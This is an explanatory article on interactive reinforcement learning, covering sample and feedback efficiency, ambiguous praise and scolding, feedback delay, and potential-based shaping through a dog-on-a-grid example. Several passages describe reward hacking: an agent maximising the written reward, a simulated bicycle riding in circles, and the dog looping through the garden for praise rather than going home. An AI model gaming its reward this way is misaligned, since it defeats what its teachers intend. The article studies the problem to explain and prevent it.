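# Sample efficiency and ambiguous human feedback in interactive reinforcement learning

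## Teaching an agent with praise, correction and silence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries an action, receives a number that grades the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person teaches the agent as it acts. The teacher praises, scolds or corrects the agent, compares two of its attempts, or stays silent, and the agent adjusts its behaviour in response. Robots, game-playing programs and chatbots have learned partly this way.

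Teaching an agent this way resembles training a pet and has the same two difficulties. The teacher has limited patience, so an agent that needs thousands of signals may never get them. The signals are also ambiguous. "Good dog" might refer to the dog's last step, to its progress since last week, or to where it seems to be heading.

### The dog and the house

A small task that Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) devised for *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a study of how people train virtual dogs, illustrates these difficulties. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles. Its owner wants it to reach the house at the top right by following a path up the left column and along the top row. The other four tiles are garden, and the dog should stay out of them.

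| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | P3 (path) | P4 (path) | H (house) |
| **Middle** | P2 (path) | G1 (garden) | G2 (garden) |
| **Bottom** | P1 (path, start) | G3 (garden) | G4 (garden) |

The dog moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right, and cannot leave the grid. It has two possible moves from a corner tile, three from the middle of a side and four from the centre, which makes 24 across the grid. The owner's route uses four of them: up, up, right, right. After each move the owner can respond on a sliding scale with five marked points: a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (+0.5) and a few treats (+1).

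### States, actions and values

A *state*, $s$, is the situation the agent is in, here the tile under the dog. An *action*, $a$, is something the agent can do in that state, such as walking up. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state. The *target policy* is the one the teacher wants the agent to learn. Here, the dog should walk up at P1 and P2, and right at P3 and P4.

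A *reward*, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, is the number that the environment supplies for the action at step $t$. Suppose for now that entering the house gives a reward of 1, that every other move gives 0, and that the walk ends at the house. Three of the four moves on the owner's route then earn nothing, although the dog cannot reach the house without them. For this reason the agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones counting for less:

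$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four-move walk has a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and a walk that takes two extra moves has a return of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction could go on for ever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner.

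Three further quantities measure how good a situation or a move is. The *state value* is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The *action value* is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

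The *advantage* is the difference between the two, and it measures how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average in that state. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a framework for training robots, defines it in the usual way:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The advantage is the least intuitive of these because it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the move. Suppose a dog already follows the target policy perfectly. At P2 it is three moves from the house, so $V(\text{P2}) = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. It already goes up from there, so $Q(\text{P2}, \text{up})$ is also 0.81 and the advantage is zero.

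Suppose a second dog goes up from P2 half the time and back down to P1 the other half, but follows the target policy everywhere else. Going up still has an action value of 0.81, since the rest of the walk is the same. But the state value is only about 0.68, because the dog turns back half the time. For this dog, the advantage is about +0.13 for going up and −0.13 for going down. Going up has the same consequences for both dogs, but only the second does better than usual by doing it.

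### Why a person takes part

The reward of 1 for the house is flawed because it does not favour the path over the garden. Six routes lead from P1 to the house in four moves, each with a return of 0.729, and five of them cross the garden. An agent that maximised its return might therefore still trample the flowers on every walk.

On this grid the owner can repair the reward by subtracting a point for each garden tile, but repairs are much harder to get right in larger tasks. Murphy describes the general failure, *reward hacking*, in which an agent maximises the reward as written but doesn't produce the result its writer wanted. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. One of their examples is a household robot that must learn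 where its new owners like things put away. They add that for matters of taste, a true reward function may not exist.

In such cases the teacher's judgements can stand in for the missing reward. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, describes many methods for environments with no predefined reward. The agent uses the teacher's signals to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how the teacher would judge a given behaviour, and then learns from the predictions.

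Learning can be too slow even when the reward is correct. A dog that wanders at random gets no information from the reward until it happens to enter the house, and on a larger grid that could take a very long time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that an agent may need millions of training samples to play a single video game well. A teacher who comments along the way can make the search shorter and safer. Safety matters more for a robot in a kitchen than for a virtual dog, and Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) list preventing catastrophic failures in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* among the reasons for having people present while a robot learns.

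The teacher only has to recognise good behaviour, not be good at the task. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, an agent outperformed the people who had trained it with praise and criticism.

### A signal is not a reward

Praise and scolding fit easily on a scale from −1 to +1, which can lead designers to treat them as rewards for the agent. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out that psychologists have often made a similar assumption about people and animals, that praise and punishment from others work through the same learning mechanisms as good and bad outcomes in the environment.

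But the two numbers have different origins. An environment's reward is part of the task. The same move from the same tile earns the same reward on average, whichever dog makes it and on whatever day, and the agent's aim is by definition to accumulate as much of it as possible. A teacher's signal comes from someone who has a target policy in mind and chooses signals in order to bring the agent closer to it. Ho and colleagues (2019) write this as two functions. A teaching strategy $T$ takes the whole history of the interaction, $h_t$, and yields a feedback policy $F_t$, which in turn assigns a signal $f_t$ to the latest move:

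$$T : h_t \mapsto F_t \qquad\qquad F_t : (s_t, a_t) \mapsto f_t$$

The subscript on $F_t$ shows that feedback, unlike a reward function, can change over time. An owner may praise the move from P1 to P2 on the first day and ignore it on the fifth, when the dog does it reliably, even though the task and what the owner wants have not changed. Metz and colleagues would add that the signal also depends on the teacher's knowledge and tiredness. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the recognition that human feedback is not a reward as the main theoretical contribution of research on human teaching signals.

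### Three moves and their possible meanings

Baraka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of signal a teacher can give. In a *demonstration* the teacher performs the task, as when the owner walks the path while the dog watches. In a *correction* the teacher points out an error and indicates something better, perhaps with a tug on the lead towards the path. An *evaluation* grades what the agent did, and a *ranking* orders two or more attempts from better to worse. Evaluations, or *evaluative feedback*, take the teacher little effort but leave much unspecified. A dog scolded for one of the four moves at G1 does not learn from the scolding which of the other three to make.

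Consider this short record of evaluative feedback:

1. From P1 the dog walks up to P2. The owner praises it.
2. From P2 it turns right, into the garden at G1. The owner scolds it.
3. From G1 it walks up to P4, back on the path. The owner stays silent.

The praise after the first move has at least four plausible interpretations. An *interpretation* is the rule a learner uses to turn a signal into a change in its behaviour.

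- It could be a prize, worth having for its own sake, so that the dog should behave in whatever way collects the most praise.
- It could be a verdict on the step, telling the dog that up is the right move at P1.
- It could be a remark on improvement, telling the dog that up is better than what it usually does at P1.
- It could be encouragement for the next step, telling the dog to carry on upwards from P2.

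For this one move, the first three interpretations have the same practical effect, since each makes the dog more likely to go up from P1. Ho and colleagues observe that if the whole task were a single choice, such as which lever to press, nobody could tell from the signals whether the teacher meant them as prizes or as verdicts. The interpretations have different effects once there are several moves. If praise is a prize, the dog gains by going back to P1 to earn more. If praise is a verdict, more of it only confirms what the dog has already learned. If praise is a remark on improvement, the dog should expect less of it as its habits get better, and should not take the decline as criticism. If praise is encouragement, it applies to a move the dog never made, because the dog turned right at P2.

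The scolding is not much clearer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that human feedback can concern, among other things, a particular action, a wrong guess about the goal or a general preference, and warns against treating these interchangeably. The owner might be objecting to the right turn at P2, to the dog seeming to think the garden is the destination, or to the dog walking on flowers anywhere. The first objection applies to one move out of 24, while the last applies to every move into any of the four garden tiles, so an agent that correctly guesses the last can learn far more from the same scolding.

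Leaving the garden was surely the right thing to do, yet the owner stayed silent. Perhaps the owner praises only steps along the path, was still annoyed, or was looking elsewhere. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) therefore treat signals as communication whose meaning depends on the teacher's strategy. Under some strategies silence is informative too, so recording it as 0 is already an interpretation.

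### Two measures of efficiency

*Sample efficiency* concerns how little experience of the environment an agent needs to learn a task, measured on the grid by the number of moves the dog makes. *Feedback efficiency* concerns how few human signals it needs, measured by the number of praises, scoldings and other responses. The two often improve together, since an agent that learns in fewer moves gives its teacher fewer moves to comment on, but improving one can also worsen the other.

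Suppose that an owner who comments on every move can train the dog in 40 moves. That costs 40 moves and 40 signals. Another owner lets the dog roam alone for 400 moves, until it has learned where every move leads, and then answers one question about each of the nine tiles: path, garden or house? The dog can now work out the route. This second method uses ten times as much experience and fewer than a quarter as many signals. (The figures are invented, but the exchange they illustrate is real.)

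Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, analyse a method of the second kind. Their agent first explores the environment with no reward, and only then asks a person to rate a small number of selected state-action pairs. They prove that it can come as close as desired to the best policy with a number of questions on the order of $H \dim_R^2$, even when the answers contain random errors. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\dim_R$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. The bound doesn't include the work of exploring, and without a reward to narrow the search the agent has to visit places that may turn out not to matter. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also has the agent gather behaviour before asking for judgements, and proves that this takes less human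 feedback than earlier methods.

Calling a method "efficient" therefore means little without saying what it uses less of. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) separately considers the reward lost while learning, the computing time, and the number of questions put to a person. Its algorithm requests a comparison of two attempts only when its prediction of which one the person would prefer is very uncertain. Which of the three measures matters most depends on the setting. Moves in a simulator take little time and do no damage, so using more of them to reduce the teacher's work is usually worthwhile. This is less clear for a physical robot, which moves in real time and can break things.

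*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), which trained simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, gives a rough estimate of how much feedback a teacher can provide. It treats about a hundred signals as manageable and thousands as more than anyone could sensibly give. Even a hundred is more work than it sounds, because people in the study often found the questions hard to answer, and the researchers had to add a button for skipping them.

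## Why learning from human signals takes so many of them

If a teacher can sensibly give about a hundred signals, an agent can learn only tasks that need no more than that. Information theory sets a minimum number of signals for any task, which no learner can beat. Real teaching takes more signals than the minimum, partly because of how people respond and partly because the agent may misunderstand them.

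### A lower limit in bits

Take a task with 12 situations and 4 possible moves in each, where one move per situation is right. There are $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, possible target policies. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so one bit halves the number of candidates. Getting from 16.8 million candidates to one takes

$$\log_2 4^{12} = 12 \times 2 = 24 \text{ bits.}$$

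A yes-or-no signal that is never wrong carries at most 1 bit, so the learner needs at least 24 of them. Mistakes reduce what a signal carries. If the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time, the most a signal can carry is

$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

Dividing 24 by this figure gives the least number of signals that can identify the policy reliably.

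| Error rate | Bits per signal, at most | Signals needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 24 |
| 8.5% | 0.58 | about 41 |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 200 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The agent needs about eight times as many signals from a teacher who is right 70% of the time as from one who is always right. It needs fewer if each signal carries more information. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) assign $\log_2 n$ bits to a signal that names the right one of $n$ actions. With four actions, each signal carries 2 bits, so 12 faultless suggestions could be enough.

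The figure of 24 bits rests on two assumptions. One is that all policies are equally likely at the start. On the dog's grid, the eight tiles outside the house allow 2,592 policies, or 11.3 bits. A dog that is already certain its owner wants one of the six shortest routes has only $\log_2 6$, or 2.6 bits, left to learn, and three error-free signals could be enough to identify the route. But if the owner wants a detour, this dog has already ruled out the right answer and can't learn it from any number of signals.

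The other assumption is that nothing learned in one situation applies to another. If the 12 situations fell into three known groups, each with a single right move, 6 bits would be enough. Without such shortcuts, people could not give enough signals for larger tasks. Bignold and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 bands each, giving 400 situations with three possible actions in each. Learning each situation separately would take about 634 bits, but the 20 students who trained the car gave advice on only about nine steps each.

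Yet the best policy is simply to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. An agent that generalised correctly could learn this from a handful of signals, but it could also generalise incorrectly. For example, a dog scolded for turning right into the garden might conclude that right turns are bad, even though the last two moves to the house are both to the right.

### Only what the agent tries

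Reaching the minimum also requires every signal to split the remaining candidates in half. Evaluative feedback rarely does this, because the teacher comments only on the move the agent made. When four moves are equally likely to be right, the first attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, so feedback on it provides 0.81 bits of information. An agent that tries the moves one after another needs an average of 2.25 error-free signals to find the right one, or 27 for all 12 situations.

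That is close to 24, but the gap widens as the number of possible moves grows. With 16 moves, 4 bits would identify the right one, but trying them in turn takes more than eight verdicts on average. This assumes the agent never repeats a move. An agent that keeps making a move it already knows is right learns nothing from further praise.

### Late signals

People need time to react. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay between an event and a person's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. Each signal could therefore refer to any of about 18 actions:

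$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.033} \approx 18$$

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which action deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. Identifying one action among 18 equally likely ones takes about 4.2 bits, but a yes-or-no signal carries at most one. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) notes that uncertainty about which action is responsible is especially serious for agents that act frequently.

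The delay does harm mainly when the agent's behaviour changes. If the robot drove forward throughout those 0.6 seconds, praise for driving forward is correct whichever of the 18 decisions the teacher had in mind.

The Mountain Car results fit this account. Ten of the students judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it which way to accelerate next. Both groups had half a second per step, which they could lengthen or shorten. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the judgements, and Bignold and colleagues think lateness is the likely reason. The best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late suggestion tends to remain correct, but an untrained car acts almost at random, so a late judgement often falls on a different action from the one the student meant. The wrong suggestions came mostly in the middle of the valley, where the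 best action changes. The study had ten people per group and did not test delay directly, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

Late feedback can also teach the opposite of what the person intended. In the earlier example of the dog walking through the garden, its three moves met with praise, a scolding and silence. If each response arrives one move late, the dog is praised for entering the garden and scolded for leaving it. It learns to walk into the flowers and stay there, even though the owner made no mistake. Some learning methods compensate by shifting each signal back in time or spreading it over several recent actions.

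### How many signals people give

Teachers tend to give fewer signals as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies that observed this, and mention that teachers may be getting tired or may respond less because the agent has improved.

Even willing teachers give feedback slowly. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 answers from a language model for harmlessness and another 100 for helpfulness. They took 56 to 57 seconds per judgement on average, or about 64 an hour without breaks. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot. They took about 27 seconds to answer one of the system's queries and 9 to choose a behaviour to try on the robot. At 64 judgements an hour, giving the 200 signals in the table would take over three hours, even though the task has only 12 situations.

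People give far fewer signals when they are busy with something else. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot fetched and carried. The participants rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether the robot kept enough distance from others. In sessions of at most 15 minutes, people who could rate whenever they liked gave 5.24 ratings on average, and those prompted after every third crate gave 9.22. These averages exclude four others who gave no ratings.

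The extra ratings may not have added much information. Prompted ratings were 93% positive, against 78% for volunteered ones, and a learner gains little information from a rating it could have predicted. At those proportions, a prompted rating carries at most 0.37 bits and a volunteered one 0.76. By this rough measure, the five volunteered ratings could hold slightly more information than the nine prompted ones (4.0 bits against 3.4). Volunteered ratings also corresponded more closely to how safe people later said they had felt. But the prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robot followed a fixed navigation program, so the experiment doesn't show which ratings would have trained it better.

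Recent evidence on how long hours affect quality comes from labelling text. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over seven batches of 500. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds between labels during training to under 9, and gave longer runs of identical labels.

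The best predictor of disagreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. The pattern also looks like fatigue, although speed did not predict disagreement. Later batches had both longer gaps and more tired students, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of delay and fatigue.

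Standards may shift faster still when people score an agent continuously. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) assumes that a teacher's scoring standard is stable only within windows of about five seconds, though this limit was not measured.

### Noise and misinterpretation

The table of error rates assumes that a teacher's mistakes are random and that the learner knows what the signals mean. Random mistakes are called *noise*, and more signals reduce their effect. But more signals can worsen a *misinterpretation*, where the learner takes a signal to mean something other than what the teacher meant.

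The dog's move from P2 back down to P1 is wrong. The dog assumes that each signal is a verdict on the move and that 30% of verdicts are mistaken. Suppose both assumptions are true of its first owner. After one signal, the dog has a 30% chance of believing that going down is right. If it follows the majority of signals, that chance falls to 16% after five signals and to under 3% after 21.

A second owner never makes a mistake but follows a different rule, praising the dog whenever it reaches a path tile and scolding it whenever it reaches a garden tile. Since P1 is on the path, going back down to it earns praise every time. If the dog starts undecided, each praise multiplies its odds that going down is right by $0.7/0.3$. It is 70% sure after one signal, 98.6% sure after five, and practically certain after 21. Going up from P2 earns the same praise, so if the dog assesses each move separately,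 it becomes equally sure of both and may pace up and down the left column forever.

The second owner's signals are better, because a dog that understood them as comments on tiles would learn exactly where the path and garden are. Similarly, the formula for $C(\varepsilon)$ implies that an owner who is always wrong supplies a full bit per signal, provided the dog knows to reverse it.

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case on the TurtleBot in which correct praise undid good behaviour. They used TAMER, a learning method that treats praise as an estimate of how good an action is. They first used many rewards in quick succession to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward. The trainer meant the single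 reward as approval, but it was smaller than the totals from the earlier bursts, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until driving forward scored higher.

A teacher's condition can also cause errors that do not average out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that this can happen when people compare a language model's answers under stress. The effects of stress average out over many labels if they are independent and scatter evenly around a stable preference. But if stress is common and pushes judgements in one direction, collecting more labels does not remove the bias. The same problem arises if an owner trains the dog only in the evenings, when they are always short-tempered. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test the hypothesis but have not measured the size of the effect.

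A learner with noisy signals needs more of them or a more careful teacher, but one that misinterprets its signals needs a different rule. It may be hard to tell from the signals alone which change is needed. Baraka and colleagues describe distinguishing poor teaching from a wrong model of what the user wants as an open problem in robot learning.

### How often and how consistently to advise

A simulated teacher lets researchers separately vary how often advice is given and how often it is wrong, which is hard to do with a person. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that had to wipe a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. The task had 53 situations and seven actions. A second program, which had already learned the task, sometimes gave the robot advice on what to do next. The researchers varied how often it gave advice,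 how often the advice was right (its *consistency*), and how often the robot followed it. They trained 100 robots for 3,000 attempts each.

The consistency of the advice mattered much more than its frequency. When the advice was always right, robots that followed only a quarter of it still earned far more reward than robots learning alone. When it was right 75% of the time, robots gained no significant advantage, and more frequent advice tended to lower their reward slightly. With advice on a quarter of the steps, raising consistency from 80% to 95% took robots from doing about as well as they would have alone to doing about as well as with perfect advice.

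This result is worse than the amount of information in the advice would suggest. If wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the other six actions, advice that is right 75% of the time still carries about 1.35 bits, while a yes-or-no answer that is always correct carries at most 1 bit. The robots could not use most of that information because they acted on each suggestion as it came and did not pool repeated suggestions, which would have let random errors cancel. Errors also had severe consequences in this task, since a wrong action could end the attempt with a reward of −1. In a task where errors mattered less, 75% accuracy might be good enough.

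Skill at the task did not guarantee good advice. One candidate teacher had learned the shortest way to clean the table and earned the most reward itself. Another had earned less but had explored two ways to clean it, and its pupils learned faster and ended with more reward. Beginners get into situations that a specialist has never seen, and the specialist gives poor advice in those situations.

Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) studied feedback frequency alone in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated the arms of two robots, the small humanoid NAO and the industrial KUKA, with two to seven moving joints. Each arm had to reach a target. After each movement, a program checked with a set probability whether the hand had moved further from the target. If it had, the arm undid the movement and tried another. They compared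 11 probabilities, from 0 to 0.99, with 20 agents at each.

No single feedback frequency was best. For the four-joint NAO arm, near-constant feedback reduced the failure rate by about 50 percentage points early in training compared with no feedback, but its best result was 3 points worse. The seven-joint KUKA arm showed the reverse. By the time the fastest learners had reached a 10% failure rate, the failure rate with near-constant feedback was about 81 points higher than with no feedback, and the rate with feedback on a fifth of movements was about 3 points lower than with no feedback. Over the whole of training, feedback on half the movements gave the best result, about 7 points better than no feedback, while near-constant feedback was about 2 points better than no feedback.

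Harnack and colleagues suspect that too much correction makes practice too easy. If the teacher keeps undoing an arm's mistakes, the arm rarely gets into bad positions, so it doesn't learn to recover from them, and it has no teacher in the test. They also tuned the learning settings for arms without feedback, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

They also tried changing the frequency of feedback during training. A KUKA arm with two joints began with no feedback, then received it on half its movements, and finally on almost all of them. Over all of training, it performed better than arms that received feedback at a fixed frequency. People usually give the least feedback at the end of training, so a human teacher would find this schedule hard to keep.

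## Praise interpreted as a reward to maximise

The *reward interpretation* treats praise as a prize. The learner puts the teacher's signal $f_t$ where the environment's reward $r_t$ would go, then looks for the behaviour that collects the largest discounted sum of signals. Ho and colleagues (2019) define such a learner by the value it assigns to an action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t]$$

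In each state the learner takes the action with the highest value. The problem comes from the terms after $f_t$. Because of them, an action that earns a scolding now can still be the best choice if it lets the agent earn more praise later.

The idea comes from animal training. Psychologists use the word *shaping* for teaching a behaviour by rewarding steps towards it. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a button first gives it food for approaching the button, then for touching it, and then only for pecking it. In the 1990s robot builders borrowed the word and the method, and one group turned an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot while the robot was working. This required no new learning algorithm, because existing ones could maximise a person's signals as readily as any other reward.

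### Cobot and a prosthetic arm

Cobot was an early agent that learned this way from the general public. It operated in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted and acted by typing. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes how the agent chose one of nine actions every few minutes, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. The algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and, in part, to earlier ones.

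Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users responded to 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Most users responded 20 times or fewer, and for most of them Cobot's choices stayed close to random. One user responded to 594 actions and strongly preferred roll calls. For that user, Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time.

Yet the average reward Cobot received fell over the five months. Even the users whose tastes it had learned well gave fewer signals. Isbell and colleagues think satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding it and others grew bored. Cobot was getting worse by the standard measure of reinforcement learning, even though it was doing more of what the users most eager to train it wanted.

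In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues cite Cobot when they call the results of training machines by reward disappointing, with machines unlearning their lessons or acquiring unintended habits. That seems too harsh a judgement of Cobot, which did learn from people who taught it persistently. Most of the preferences it learned did not depend on the situation, which probably helped, because Cobot could gain little by steering a conversation into one state to earn praise in the next.

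In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues successfully trained a controller for a simulated prosthetic arm. The controller learned to turn electrical signals from muscles into arm movements, using a person's occasional training signals and no detailed knowledge of the task. They used an *actor-critic* method, in which one component chooses actions while another predicts the reward to come.

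The reward interpretation is also safe when a task consists of a single choice, because there is no later praise to plan for. Problems start when an agent can return to a place where it has already earned praise.

### A dog that never goes home

Suppose the dog's owner gives +1 for each right step along the path and for each step out of the garden, and −1 for every other step. This seems a sensible way to teach. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dog that walks straight to the house collects

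$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44.$$

But the dog could instead walk up, up, right, down, down and left, which takes it along the path to P4, down through the garden, and back to P1. It earns three praises, two scoldings for the steps into and through the garden, and a fourth praise for leaving. One lap is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 - 0.729 - 0.656 + 0.590 = 1.915.$$

Each further lap starts six moves later and is therefore worth $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, as much as the one before. Lapping forever is worth

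$$\frac{1.915}{1 - 0.9^6} \approx 4.09.$$

This is more than the 3.44 for going home, so the dog never enters the house. At P4, one move from the door, going in earns one point and ends the walk. Turning down into the garden brings two scoldings but is still worth about 1.89 because of the laps that follow.

A thorough dog would do even better with a shorter loop. From P2, it can go up to P3, right to P4, down to G1 and left back to P2, earning three praises for every scolding. Starting from P1, the plan is worth about 5.76. The dog therefore learns to circle through the flowers, even though the owner has marked every step correctly.

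A *positive reward cycle* is a loop of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in praise. Some of these loops earn too little to do harm. If the dog paces between P1 and P2, each round trip earns +1 and then a discounted −0.9, a gain of 0.1, but pacing forever is worth only about 0.53. A loop does harm when it earns more than the target policy, and Ho and colleagues (2019) include this condition in their formal definition. They prove that if a fixed pattern of feedback contains such a loop, no reward-maximising learner will settle on the target policy, because the learner ends up with whichever policy earns most.

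Limiting the length of a walk only partly helps. If the dog has ten moves and does not discount future rewards, it earns 6 points by walking one lap and then going home, and 4 by going straight home. It therefore walks the lap first and reaches the house on its last move.

Another option is to make the dog care less about the future. With this owner's signals, going home is the best plan if the discount factor is below about 0.74. TAMER, the method in the earlier TurtleBot example, ignores future signals altogether.

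Engineers met the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. In one early case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

### Extra rewards that create no loop

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add rewards without this side effect in 1999. Wiewiora (2011) sets it out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The designer first gives every state a score, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which works like height on a hill. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must then be the discounted change in height:

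$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, it is easy to see why no loop pays. A dog that returns to its starting tile has gone down exactly as far as it has gone up, so its gains and losses cancel. With discounting, all the intermediate potentials still drop out of the sum, and after $n$ moves the total is

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends on where the dog starts, where it is now and how many moves it has made, but not on the route it took. This is why Ng, Harada and Russell could prove, under standard conditions, that any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them.

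On the grid, the potential of each path tile is minus the number of steps left to the house, so it is −4 at P1, −3 at P2, −2 at P3 and −1 at P4. The potential is 0 at the house and −5 on every garden tile. With a discount factor of 0.9, an owner who follows the formula responds quite differently from one who marks each step right or wrong.

| Move | Owner who marks steps right or wrong | Owner who follows the formula |
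|---|---|---|
| P1 up to P2 | +1 | +1.3 |
| P2 up to P3 | +1 | +1.2 |
| P3 right to P4 | +1 | +1.1 |
| P4 right to the house | +1 | +1.0 |
| P4 down to G1 | −1 | −3.5 |
| G1 down to G3 | −1 | +0.5 |
| G3 left to P1 | +1 | +1.4 |
| Six-step loop, repeated forever | 4.09 | 4.00 |
| Walk straight to the house | 3.44 | 4.00 |

The owner's signals now favour neither the loop nor the house. If the environment itself gives a reward of 1 for entering the house, the straight walk rises to 4.73 and scores higher than the loop. If the owner's signals are the only reward, as the reward interpretation assumes, the dog has no reason to choose the house over the loop. The formula protects an existing correct reward but cannot replace a missing one. It also wouldn't keep the dog off the flowers, because a four-move route through the garden earns the same 4.73.

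Few owners would work out these signals unaided. They would have to score all nine tiles, penalise one step into the garden almost three times as heavily as they praise a step on the path, and then reward the dog for walking from one flower bed to the next. Ho and colleagues argue more generally in *Social is special* that each reward for progress raises the value of stepping back to earn it again, so a teacher has to offset it with punishments elsewhere. The larger the task, the more moves the teacher has to watch and balance. Ho and colleagues (2019) point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake.

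Partial repairs can also fail. If the first owner stops praising the dog for leaving the garden, the dog still earns more reward from the short loop than from going home. If the owner keeps all the praise and relies on punishment, the penalty for a step into the garden must exceed about 2.1 points, which is over twice the harshest punishment on the scale.

A simple solution is to praise the dog only for entering the house and scold it for entering the garden. Going home is then worth 0.729 and no loop earns anything. But an owner who does this gives up guidance along the way, which is the main advantage of teaching.

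Signals that satisfy the formula also convey less than they seem to. Wiewiora compared two learners that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every move. One learner receives these signals. The other receives none but starts with every estimate raised by the potential of its state. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections, and under most common rules for choosing actions they behave identically. An owner who followed the formula on every walk would be giving the dog nine numbers that a programmer could have set beforehand. Badly chosen numbers can still make learning very slow.

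### Whether people create loops

The dog's failure would matter less if people did not give praise that creates positive reward cycles. Ho and colleagues (2019) ran experiments to test whether they do. Teachers who think of praise as an incentive would be expected to avoid or remove these cycles, while teachers who use praise to tell the dog which actions are right would have no reason to.

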